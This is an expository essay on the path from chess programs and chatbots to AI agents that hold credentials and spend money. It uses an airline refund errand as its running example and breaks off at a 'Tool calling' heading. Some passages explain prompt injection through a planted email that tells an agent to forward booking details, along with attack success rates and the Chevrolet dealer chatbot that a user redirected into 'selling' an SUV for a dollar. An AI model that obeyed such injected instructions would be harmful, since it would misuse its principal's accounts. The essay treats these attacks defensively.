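# From chess programs to chatbots to AI agents that hold credentials and spend money

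## Terms, and the stages from answering to acting

An *AI agent* is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools that change things outside the conversation. It may send email, edit files, fill in forms on websites or pay for something. Most current agents run on a language model, as chatbots do. A *chatbot* answers in text and changes nothing outside the conversation by itself, so a person has to carry out any action that follows. If a flight is cancelled, for example, a chatbot can explain how to get a refund, while an agent with the right tools can request it.

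Suppose a passenger uses a credit card to book two seats from Chicago to Denver, one for herself and one for her brother. The airline cancels the flight, and she turns down the later one it offers and accepts no voucher or other compensation. Under a U.S. Department of Transportation rule, the airline now owes her an automatic refund within 7 business days, the deadline for credit card payments. The department has postponed a separate rule on how airlines classify delays, but the right to a refund still stands, as a travel expert explains in CBS News' *Airline delay rule that could affect hotel, meal vouchers pushed back*. Three weeks later, the refund has not arrived.

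If she uses a chatbot, she describes what happened and gets a letter. She looks up the booking reference, corrects whatever the chatbot guessed wrong, finds the airline's claim page and sends the letter herself. Then she watches her card statement.

An agent needs only the request. It searches her mailbox for the booking confirmation and the cancellation notice, logs in to the airline's website, fills in the claim and submits it. A week later it checks the card account for the credit. She may see nothing between making the request and getting the message that the money has arrived.

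Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. In the refund example, airlines often offer vouchers, and the automatic refund goes to passengers who decline them. If a chatbot recommends the voucher, the passenger can ignore that poor advice, but an agent that clicks "accept" may have given up her refund.

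### The terms, applied to the refund

A language model only produces output, so other software has to act on it. A *tool call* is structured output that this software carries out, such as an instruction in a fixed format to search the mailbox for messages from the airline. The software runs the search and feeds the results back to the model as more text. The model then produces the next tool call, and the loop continues until the model gives a final answer or something stops it.

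In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) call the software around the model the harness. It determines which tools the model can call, handles passwords, sets cost limits and holds actions back for approval. They write the whole system as S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which it acts and U the user or institution that delegates the task. Separating M from H helps avoid the common error of blaming the model for a fault in the harness. If the mailbox search returns only ten messages at a time and the agent misses the cancellation notice, the fault may lie in H, and a better M might not help.

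The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. In the refund case, the principal is the passenger. Her brother is not a principal, even though his seat is in the same booking and anyone with her login can change his ticket on the airline's website. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) also says that access to a customer's account does not give an agent authority over every traveller in a booking.

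A *credential* is anything that proves to a service who is asking, such as a password, a one-time code, a key or an access token. An agent with the passenger's airline password can do nearly everything in her account that she can. An *access token* is a credential that a service issues to one application. The service can limit what the token allows and set it to expire, and the passenger can revoke it without changing her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the technical standard for such tokens, gives the example of a printing service that collects a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site without learning her password.

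The *scope* of a credential is the list of actions it permits. *Read access* is permission to see information in an account, and *write access* is permission to change something in it, including by moving money. The agent needs only read access to the mailbox to find the cancellation notice. With write access, it could also send and delete mail. Scopes can be narrower still. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues for permissions that name the allowed operations, such as read-only access to particular rows of a dataset. Similarly, the passenger could give the agent a token that opens only messages from the airline. For the last step, an *open banking connection* would be enough. Through this bank-approved channel, an outside application reads account data without the customer's password, so the agent could see the refund arrive but could not move it.

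Booking another flight, unlike getting a refund, would require the agent to spend the passenger's money. For that she would want a *spending mandate*, a recorded authorisation that states what an agent may buy, from whom, up to what amount and until when. Hers might cover one economy seat to Denver, from either of two airlines, for at most $300, until noon on Friday. T.J. Marlin, the chief executive of Guardrail Technologies, called for something similar when he told Scripps News that an AI that handles money needs clear limits, a way to stop it and a record of what it did.

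*Untrusted content* is text or images that an agent reads and that its principal did not write. In the refund errand, this includes nearly everything, from the airline's web pages to the rest of the inbox. *Prompt injection* means instructions placed in untrusted content that an agent follows as if its principal had given them. For example, someone could email the passenger a fake cancellation notice that includes an instruction to forward her booking details to another address. The passenger's request and the stranger's email both reach the model as text, and the model may fail to tell them apart. The sender does not need her password because the agent already holds valid credentials. Security researchers have an older term, *confused deputy*, for a program with legitimate privileges that an outsider tricks into misusing them.

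Testers measure the weakness with an *attack success rate*, the share of attempted attacks that make the agent take the harmful action. If they plant 200 such emails and ten of them make the agent forward the details, the rate is 5%. The rate depends on the emails as much as on the agent, because cleverer emails would probably raise it.

Finally, a *reversible action* is one whose effect someone can undo with little effort or expense. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives emailing a customer as an example of an irreversible action. Reversibility depends largely on who else has to cooperate. The passenger can easily delete her own draft letter, but only the airline can take back a voucher and restore the refund.

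### Four stages

| Stage | What it takes in | What it can change | Who carries out the effect | Can someone undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game program | The position on the board and the rules | The position on the board | The program, or a person who moves the piece for it | Often not within the game, but the loss ends with the game |
| Chatbot | What the user types or pastes in | Nothing outside the conversation | The user, who sends the letter or leaves it | Yes, until the user acts on the answer |
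| Chatbot with tools | The user's messages, plus pages and files that its tools fetch | Little: search queries, drafts, files in a workspace | Software runs the tool calls; the user still submits the claim | Mostly, though nobody can recall a query once an outside website has received it |
| Agent with credentials and payment | All of the above, plus the contents of the principal's accounts | Messages, claims, bookings, account settings, money | The airline, mail service or bank, which treats the request as the principal's own | It varies by action: a claim is easy to withdraw, a sent email is not, and a payment may need the recipient's or the bank's help |

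A game program cannot help with a refund. At the third stage, the chatbot could look up the current refund rule and the airline's claim page before drafting the letter, so it would guess much less, but the passenger would still have to send it.

People draw the boundary between the last two rows in different places. Anthropic counts as an agent any AI system with tools that let it take actions, which would include many chatbots with tools. Staufer and colleagues include a system in their index only if it works with little oversight, makes at least three tool calls towards a goal without step-by-step instructions, has write access to a computer and can cope with vague requests. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition is much broader, covering anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, including a chess program. Any statistic on how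 many agents exist, or how often they fail, therefore depends heavily on the definition used.

The rows also describe whole systems, and a system in the bottom row spends much of its time on harmless steps. In the refund errand, the agent may open twenty emails before it does anything that matters. For this reason, *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends that the agent pause before the first consequential change and that developers document classes of action separately (read-only inspection, local reversible edits, outside communication, payments and so on) instead of giving the agent one overall level.

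### Capability, autonomy and access

Zhu and Cai object to the phrase "more agentic" because it can mean a stronger model, richer software around the model, a longer task or a more consequential environment, and none of these implies the others. For this reason, the table should not be read as a single scale from less to more agentic. For an agent that works in somebody's accounts, the useful distinction is between *capability* (what it can do), *autonomy* (how long it acts without asking) and *access* (what its credentials permit).

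Capability can rise while the other two stay the same. The passenger might switch her agent to a stronger model but keep the same logins and the rule that it must check with her before submitting anything. The new model might notice in the fare conditions that the airline also owes her the baggage fee, but it can still open only the accounts the old one could. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a governance framework from ExxonMobil, compares this with employment, where someone may be fully able to do a task alone and still need approval first.

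*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement, and treats it as a choice developers make. A very capable agent that has to consult its user before every action has little autonomy. In the paper's opposite case, an agent that can only call a calculator runs in the background all day with nobody watching, so it has a lot of autonomy but can do hardly any harm. People confuse autonomy with capability partly because researchers often measure both in the same way. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and metrics, reports that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

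Access can change in a minute without any change to the model. Suppose the passenger gets tired of permission screens and gives the agent her full mailbox password instead of a read-only token. The agent is no more capable than before and asks her just as often, but a misread instruction can now delete her mail. A weak model with broad credentials can therefore be more dangerous than a stronger model with narrow ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the term "blast radius" for the resources and effects that one mistake can reach before a new authorisation decision, and points out that a warning in the agent's instructions does not reduce it.

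Access also differs from authority, meaning what the principal would currently approve. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent that its owners tested for calm markets. When a severe disruption occurs, the model, strategy and credentials are unchanged, but the grounds for letting the agent trade alone no longer hold. Shajari would then restrict it to smaller positions or to recommendations. Similarly, on a smaller scale, the login still works after the passenger has her refund, even though the reason for it has expired.

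Writers on the subject do not share this vocabulary. For Feng and colleagues, "agency" depends partly on the tools an agent has, so it overlaps with access. Zheng and colleagues' "allowed autonomy" combines how closely people supervise an agent with how reversible its actions must be. That is practical for a company that has to approve or reject a project, but it fits some household cases poorly. An agent that checks a bank balance every night for a month, unsupervised and with read-only access, has a lot of autonomy and very little access, and a single level cannot represent both.

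### Kinds of evidence

Claims about agents rest on different kinds of evidence. The historical record shows what happened when people let earlier programs act, though those programs worked differently. Technical papers and product documents establish that a system exists and how its makers meant it to work. Zhu and Cai note that availability is evidence that a company deployed an interface, but not that the interface is reliable. Theoretical arguments can show how harm could occur, but not how often. Controlled tests give rates under fixed conditions, but a score alone doesn't show how the agent reached it, so *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) asks evaluators to read the step-by-step records too. Tests are also poor at detecting rare events. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that an agent that fails once in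 a million attempts will pass a 1,000-attempt test 999 times out of 1,000, so a clean result barely distinguishes it from one that never fails. Live trials use real websites and real money, but usually have few runs. If researchers also randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system, they can draw conclusions about its effect on those people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that neither benchmarks nor adversarial testing can support such conclusions. Usage data show what people actually delegate to agents, but only the part the provider can see. Anthropic, for example, could not tell whether the financial trades in its logs ever went through. Incident reports prove that a failure is possible, but they give no failure rate because nobody counts the uneventful runs. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues,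 2026) separates cases in which someone suffered a loss from those in which a researcher only demonstrated a flaw. Contracts and law settle who owes what to whom, but someone who is owed money may still not receive it, as with the passenger whose refund was missing.

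## The historical record of chess programs, trading programs and chatbots

Game programs have the longest record of the four stages. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described how a general-purpose computer could choose chess moves, when few such computers existed. He picked chess partly because its allowed moves and goal are sharply defined. He hoped the methods would carry over to other problems, including routing telephone calls, translating between languages and making strategic decisions in simplified military operations.

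### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

In principle, a program could play perfect chess by following every line of play to the end of the game. Shannon estimated about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves for each side, which gives roughly 10^120 lines. A machine that calculated a million lines a second would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. His program would instead look a few moves ahead and estimate how good the resulting positions were. To do this, it could work out a total, T, for each side:

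T = 200K + 9Q + 5R + 3(B + N) + p − 0.5(D + S + I) + 0.1M

Here K, Q, R, B, N and p count that side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count three kinds of badly placed pawn, and M is the number of legal moves. The score of a position P, written f(P), is White's total minus Black's. If White has an extra rook, Black has an extra knight and White has ten more legal moves, the score is 5 − 3 + 1 = +3. The king gets 200 so that losing it outweighs everything else. Shannon called the smaller coefficients rough estimates and offered the formula only as an illustration.

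The program chooses a move by *minimax*, which assumes that White wants the highest score and that Black will always reply with the move that gives the lowest. In Shannon's small example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, so there are nine positions to score. The score after Black's best reply is +1 for White's first option, −7 for the second and −6 for the third, so the program plays the first. One of the other moves might lead to a much better position if Black blundered, but minimax counts only Black's best reply. In symbols, White picks the move i that maximises the minimum, over Black's replies j, of the score f(M_ij M_i P), where M_i P is position P after White's move and M_ij is Black's reply.

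The number of positions a chess program has to score grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks. *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986) gives an average of about 35 legal moves per chess position. If every position has W moves and the program looks D half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one side), it has to score W^D end positions. For four half-moves, two by each side, that is 35^4 = 1,500,625 positions.

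*Alpha-beta pruning* reaches the same answer while scoring fewer positions. In Shannon's example, the program scores all three replies to White's first candidate move and finds that the move is worth +1. The first reply it tries to the second move leads to −7. Black can therefore hold White to −7 or worse, so the program drops that move without scoring the other two replies. If it also tries Black's best reply to the third move first, it scores five positions in total instead of nine. Alpha is the score White can already count on, here +1, and beta is the corresponding limit for Black. The program abandons a line as soon as it can tell from these limits that one side would never allow it.

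If the program happens to examine moves in the best possible order, the number of end positions it examines falls to W^⌈D/2⌉ + W^⌊D/2⌋ − 1, where the brackets round D/2 up and down to whole numbers. Shannon's example has W = 3 and D = 2, which gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. For chess at four half-moves, the formula gives 2 × 35² − 1 = 2,449, or about one position in 600.

| Half-moves ahead | End positions without pruning | End positions with perfect pruning |
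|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 85,749 |
| 8 | 2,251,875,390,625 | 3,001,249 |

A perfectly pruned search of eight half-moves therefore takes only about twice as much work as a full search of four. No program quite achieves this, because it would have to try the best move first, before the search has found it. Programmers instead guess which moves are likely to be best. For example, they put captures near the front of the order, because a capture often refutes a bad move.

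Alpha-beta discards only moves that cannot affect the result. Shannon had wanted a program that ignored unpromising moves altogether, as human masters do. Marsland, writing 36 years later, considered most methods of that kind unreliable because they sometimes discard the winning move. He also described a fault caused by stopping the search at a fixed depth. A program about to lose its queen may give up pawns to delay the loss until the capture lies just beyond the last move it examines, so it scores the queen as safe. In Marsland's example, the program gives up four pawns and will still lose the queen. This *horizon effect* is an early case of a program following its scoring rule exactly and doing something its programmer would call stupid, though the only consequence was a lost game.

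### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played two matches against the world champion Garry Kasparov. In Philadelphia in February 1996, it won the first game, but Kasparov won three of the next five and drew the other two to win the match 4–2. In New York in May 1997, an upgraded Deep Blue won the rematch 3½–2½, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match under tournament conditions.

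The 1996 machine searched between 50 and 100 million positions a second. For 1997, Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, gives 200 million a second, against about two positions a second for Kasparov. The 1997 machine averaged 126 million a second over its longer searches and came closer to 200 million in quiet positions. Its hardware was capable of more. According to Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, each chess chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, and the machine had 480 of them, but it could not keep them all usefully busy at once. Shannon cites an experiment in which a chess master, who thought aloud while choosing a move, considered 44 positions in all.

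A chess machine's moves were a poor guide to what had produced them. During the first game in 1997, Deep Blue made a move that looked senseless to Kasparov, and he suspected that a person had intervened. Distillations' *Thinking Machines*, a magazine history of artificial intelligence, reports that Murray Campbell, one of the machine's engineers, explained years later that a bug had kept the program from settling on a best move, so a safeguard made it play one at random to keep the game going. Shannon mentions a similar mistake from the 19th century, when Edgar Allan Poe wrote about a touring chess "automaton". Poe was right that it had a person inside, but he reasoned badly, arguing that a real machine would always win and this one sometimes lost.

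AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind presented in December 2017, did away with the hand-written scoring formula. Its programmers gave it the rules and no human games or advice about strategy. A neural network took in a position and produced two outputs: a probability for each legal move, p, and an expected result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. The program used these to decide which lines to explore further, and played against itself. After each game it adjusted the network to reduce

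(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here z is the actual result of the game, and π records how often the search had explored each move. The first term pushes the network to predict results better, and the second pushes its first impressions towards the conclusions of the longer search. Shannon had thought about a program that improved itself from its own results and had found none of the known methods practical.

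DeepMind reported that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training on 5,000 specialised processors. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from choosing better lines to examine. Chess programmers objected that DeepMind had handicapped Stockfish by giving it a fixed minute per move and little memory. A year later, DeepMind published a fuller paper reporting a 1,000-game match at tournament time limits, in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. The new match answered much of the objection.

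AlphaZero also learned Go and the Japanese game shogi by the same method, so it was more general than Deep Blue. It still depended on exact simulation, which is possible for chess because the rules are complete, but is possible for few tasks outside games. AlphaZero could play 44 million practice games without its losses harming anyone.

### Why superhuman play carried little risk

By the standards of the previous section, these programs gained an enormous amount of capability and almost no access. In Shannon's design, one part of the program lists the moves each piece could make, and another discards those that would leave the king in check. However strong the program becomes, it can only choose from the moves that remain. A move consists of a starting square and a finishing square, each out of 64, so even before the program removes the illegal moves there are 4,096 combinations, plus a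 choice of piece when a pawn reaches the far side.

The program also has all the information that matters, because neither player can hide anything and chance plays no part after the draw for colours. Shannon's version stores the position as 64 numbers, one for each square, with a few more for details such as castling rights. An opponent can set a trap on the board, but chess has no equivalent of prompt injection, in which someone slips in a message that the program mistakes for an order from its owner.

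A chess program's moves had no direct effect outside the game. In 1997 an engineer sat opposite Kasparov and made the moves that Deep Blue selected, and the program had no access to the prize money. The match affected Kasparov's reputation and IBM's publicity because people had agreed to hold it and cared who won.

Chess programs were both narrow and cut off from the world, so their record alone cannot show that limited access made them harmless. A program that is superhuman at chess and knows nothing else might do little damage even with somebody's bank password, since it would not know how to use the password. To find out whether narrowness is itself a protection, one has to look at narrow programs that had access to money.

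### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Stockbrokers had connected trading programs to the markets long before anyone had a chatbot. Knight Capital Americas, a broker in Jersey City, accounted for about 10% of trading in shares listed in the United States. One of its programs, a router named SMARS, sent customers' orders to the exchanges at high speed. On the morning of 1 August 2012, it lost the firm more than $460 million. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains how.

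The router often broke a customer's order into smaller ones. It had to count the shares bought or sold so that it would stop when the customer's order was complete. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had once done this correctly. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counting step to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The change had broken it, but nobody noticed because it was not in use.

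In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers when installing the new code, and no second person checked the work.

When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders properly. On the eighth, the reused setting started Power Peg, which sent orders and could not detect when to stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into millions of orders to the exchanges and more than 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. (The press release accompanying the SEC's order gives 4 million as the number of orders, but the SEC's order gives it as the number of trades (SEC, 2013).) Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies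 it had not meant to buy shares in. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have in 74 other companies.

From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, a system at Knight sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a huge position building up, but their monitoring screen did not show the limits, raised no automatic alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. The router stayed connected while technicians looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which left Power Peg on those servers too and spread the problem.

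| What Knight lacked | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| A second technician to check the installation | The old function stayed on the eighth server |
| A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it | 212 orders became millions, and no software objected |
| An automatic stop at a financial limit | An account with a $2 million limit took in a position in the billions |
| Alerts that someone would read | 97 emails had no effect before the market opened |
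| Instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system | The router kept trading while staff searched, and a repair made things worse |

None of these controls requires understanding Power Peg. Within seconds, a simple count of orders in and out would have shown that something was badly wrong. The exchanges had no particular reason to refuse the orders, since they came from a real broker over its own connection. A more capable router might have traded at better prices, but the check would still have been missing. In the previous section's terms, the program had very little capability, complete autonomy once the market opened, and access to more money than the firm could afford to lose.

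Knight's trading also affected people who had no dealings with the firm. In 37 stocks, prices moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Some investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

The SEC's order is stronger evidence than most accounts of failures, because the regulator examined the firm's systems and procedures. However, Knight settled the case, the first that the SEC brought under its 2010 rule on market access, by agreeing to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's account of which controls were inadequate. The trades and the loss are more certain. Knight had also had a smaller accident the previous October, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system but did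 not check others for the same weakness, and the SEC criticised it for this narrow response.

Being narrow does not make a program safe if it can spend money. But because Knight's router could only buy and sell shares, the missing controls were easy to specify. Knight could have limited the number of orders or the dollars spent. Such limits would also work for an agent's purchases, but it is much less clear how a numerical limit could separate harmful emails from useful ones.

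### From ELIZA's rules to ChatGPT

ELIZA, the first well-known chatbot, had no access to anything outside the conversation. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published an account of it in 1966. *Artificial intelligence* (Radanliev, 2024), a survey of the field's history, describes its method as pattern matching and substitution. In its best-known version, ELIZA played a psychotherapist who turns a patient's statements back into questions. The role was a clever choice because a therapist can keep a conversation going without knowing anything about the subject.

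A typical rule looks for the word "you", then any words, then "me". If someone types "It seems that you hate me", the program keeps the word in the middle and puts it into a template, giving "What makes you think I hate you". It would handle "It seems that you umbrella me" the same way. In Weizenbaum's published sample conversation, a woman types that her boyfriend made her come here. ELIZA changes "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", and repeats the sentence to her. Later she types a single word, "Bullies". The program has no rule for this word, so it falls back on a phrase it has stored and asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come here, which a reader may well take for insight.

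Weizenbaum's users confided in ELIZA. The Computer History Museum's exhibit on chatbots describes his alarm at how much emotion people put into these conversations, even when they knew that the program understood nothing. His observation is relevant to later programs because it showed that people can come to trust a program that does very little. Later in life he became a critic of his own field.

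Language models replaced the rules with prediction. The museum compares them to the phone feature that suggests the next word. Given "The airline cancelled the", a model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every *token*, which may be only part of a word). "Flight" might get 0.8 and "pilot" 0.01. During training, the computer compares these probabilities with the word that came next in an existing text, and adjusts the model to reduce a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that word. If the next word was "flight", the penalty is about 0.2. If it was "pilot", the penalty is about 4.6 and the adjustment is larger. To write an answer, the model picks a word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

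Repeating this over more than a trillion words became practical after 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the *transformer*, a design that processes the words of a text in parallel instead of one at a time. A model trained this way learns many facts, because facts help it predict text. But the penalty measures only how well the model predicted the text, so predicting a common falsehood can incur a smaller penalty than predicting an obscure truth.

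A model that only continues text is also awkward to use. If someone asks it a question, it may carry on with three more questions, as if it were writing an exam paper. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dealt with this by training on human feedback, and described the method in early 2022 for an earlier model, InstructGPT. First, people wrote good answers to sample requests, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, people ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. A second model, the *reward model*, learned to predict those rankings by giving each answer a score r. It took the probability that people would prefer answer A to answer B as

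σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so a two-point lead means that about 88% of the time people should prefer A. Finally, the computer adjusted the language model so that its answers got higher scores from the reward model. The effect was large. The people doing the rating preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

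OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way, using conversations, and released it to the public on 30 November 2022. The company warned that it sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers. Human feedback reduces such errors only as far as the people giving it can spot them. A rater who doesn't look up an airline's refund policy may well prefer a confident, helpful-sounding paragraph about it to an admission of ignorance.

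When it was released, ChatGPT could not open a web page or send a message, so its answers could cause harm only through the people who read them. Developers later connected such models to tools.

### Two chatbots that made promises

Jake Moffatt brought a case against Air Canada over a wrong answer from its chatbot. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He bought tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and then applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page that stated the policy correctly.

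Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him, which the tribunal took as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument in February 2024. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that a customer had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, which interest and fees brought to C$812.02.

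The record does not show that a language model made up the answer, although the case is sometimes described that way. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt's conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT came out. The chatbot may have been a program with fixed rules and an outdated answer. The legal point does not depend on the technology, and a small-claims decision does not bind other courts. The case does establish how the chatbot's mistake led to a financial loss, which occurred only when Moffatt bought the tickets.

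In December 2023, a year after Moffatt's conversation, Chris Bakke tried out the ChatGPT-based chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California. He told it to agree with anything the customer said and to end every reply by saying that it was a legally binding offer. Then he wrote that he wanted a new Chevrolet Tahoe, an SUV that normally costs tens of thousands of dollars, and that his budget was one dollar. The chatbot agreed and said that this was a legally binding offer.

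Bakke never got the car, and plainly never expected to. He posted screenshots, other people joined in, and the dealer took the chatbot down. No one seems to have relied on the chatbot's answer, so the harm was mostly embarrassment. But the failure was more worrying than Air Canada's, because a stranger needed only two typed sentences to redirect a chatbot that was there to serve the dealer's business. The chatbot treated a customer's instructions as if they had the dealer's authority, and prompt injection exploits the same confusion in agents.

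Both businesses still had employees between the chatbot and anything of value. The dealership's staff did not hand over the Tahoe its chatbot had agreed to sell. At Air Canada, an employee compared Moffatt's claim with the policy and rejected it. If the airline's chatbot had been able to pay refunds, it might have paid him on the terms it had described, and Air Canada would have found out from its accounts. That could have been better for Moffatt, but if the chatbot had given every bereaved customer the same wrong answer, the airline would have made a series of payments without anyone reading the claims.

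### What can be learned from these cases

Some of these cases are better documented than others. Knight's figures come from a regulator's investigation, and the facts of Moffatt's case come from a tribunal that heard both sides. The evidence for the Chevrolet exchange is mainly screenshots from the man who set it up, although the dealer did withdraw the chatbot, which fits his account. These cases all became known because someone sued, investigated or found the result funny, so, like incident reports, they show that such failures have happened but not how often.

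The record also includes no agents, meaning programs with both general abilities and the access to act on them. Knight's router had access to money but could do only one kind of thing with it. ChatGPT could discuss almost anything, but at its release it could not act on any of it. We can't safely predict how agents will fail by combining these two kinds of failure. A general system in Knight's office might have read the 97 emails and disconnected the router before the market opened, but it might also have followed instructions in an email from a stranger.

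## Papers and product releases that turned chatbots into agents

Almost a year before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI researchers described a version of GPT-3 that used a text-only browser to search the web before answering a question (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021, *WebGPT*). At each step the model received the question, part of the current page and a summary of its earlier steps, and responded with one command from a short list: search, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, quote a passage or finish. Other software carried out the command and returned the next screen of text. GPT-3 could not use these commands without training, so it learned by imitating about 6,000 sessions in which people answered questions with the same browser.

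WebGPT had no command for filling in a form. Nakano and colleagues explained that because training rewarded answers with convincing references, a model that could use forms to edit Wikipedia might have learned to write a passage there and then quote it. They considered the risk from WebGPT very low because it could only send search queries and follow existing links. For more capable models, they thought developers should have to provide stronger proof of safety before allowing web access.

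This restriction also made retrying practical. The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one a reward model scored highest. People preferred these answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. An agent that buys plane tickets can't retry this way past the payment page, because each attempt could buy another ticket.

### The agent loop

Current agents run much the same loop as WebGPT. The harness (the software around the model) puts the user's goal and a description of the available tools into the model's *context*, the text the model can use to produce its next output. The harness checks and runs each tool call, adds the result to the context, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when the model writes an answer without a tool call, when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money, or when a person interrupts.

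Suppose the passenger from the refund example now wants an agent to book her a replacement flight. She asks for one economy seat from Chicago to Denver on Saturday, arriving by 3 p.m., on either of two airlines and for at most $300. A run might go like this:

| Step | What the model wrote | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_flights(from: "Chicago", to: "Denver", day: "Saturday", cabin: "economy")` | Queried both airlines and returned three flights: (1) $212, arriving at 4:40 p.m.; (2) $268, arriving at 1:15 p.m.; (3) $340, arriving at 11:05 a.m. |
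| 2 | "Flight 1 arrives too late and flight 3 costs too much." `get_total(flight: 2)` | Requested the full price from the airline and returned $289 |
| 3 | `hold_seat(flight: 2)` | Sent the request, which the airline rejected, and returned the error "date of birth missing" |
| 4 | "Her saved profile may have it." `read_profile(field: "date of birth")` | Opened the profile and returned the date |
| 5 | `hold_seat(flight: 2, born: "1988-04-12")` | Held the seat for 20 minutes and returned the reference H7 |
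| 6 | `pay(hold: "H7", amount: 289)` | Compared the amount with the $300 limit, showed the passenger the flight and price, waited for her approval, charged her card and returned the airline's confirmation |
| 7 | "You have a seat on the flight that reaches Denver at 1:15 p.m. on Saturday. It cost $289." | Found no tool call, displayed the message and stopped |

The software enforces the price limit, so it would have refused if the model had tried to pay $340. But only the model checked the arrival time. If it had misread 4:40 as 1:40, the software would have held the wrong seat, and the passenger's last chance to notice would have been at the approval screen.

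Steps 2 and 4 include a sentence of reasoning before the tool call. This technique comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, who described the context at step t as

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_(t−1), a_(t−1), o_t),

where each o is an observation, such as a search result, and each a is an action. The model picks its next action with probability π(a_t | c_t). Because the context keeps earlier observations, one malicious email can influence all the actions that follow. ReAct enlarged the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is all possible text. An action from L is a "thought", which changes nothing outside the conversation but becomes part of the context for the next step.

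Yao and colleagues tried this on a large Google model without retraining it, by putting a few worked examples in its context. In a text-based household game, its success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems trained on thousands of examples, and in a simulated online shop it was 10 points higher. On questions that required several Wikipedia passages, it got 27.4% right, against 29.4% for a model that reasoned without looking anything up. In a sample of wrong answers, the researchers attributed 56% of the failures without lookups to invented facts or reasoning, but none of the failures with lookups. With lookups, the model instead often got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

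The thoughts may not have caused the gains. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that performance in the household game depended mainly on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, and that even using synonyms in the examples could hurt it. A method this sensitive would have trouble with a real inbox, where airlines word cancellation notices differently.

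### Tool calling

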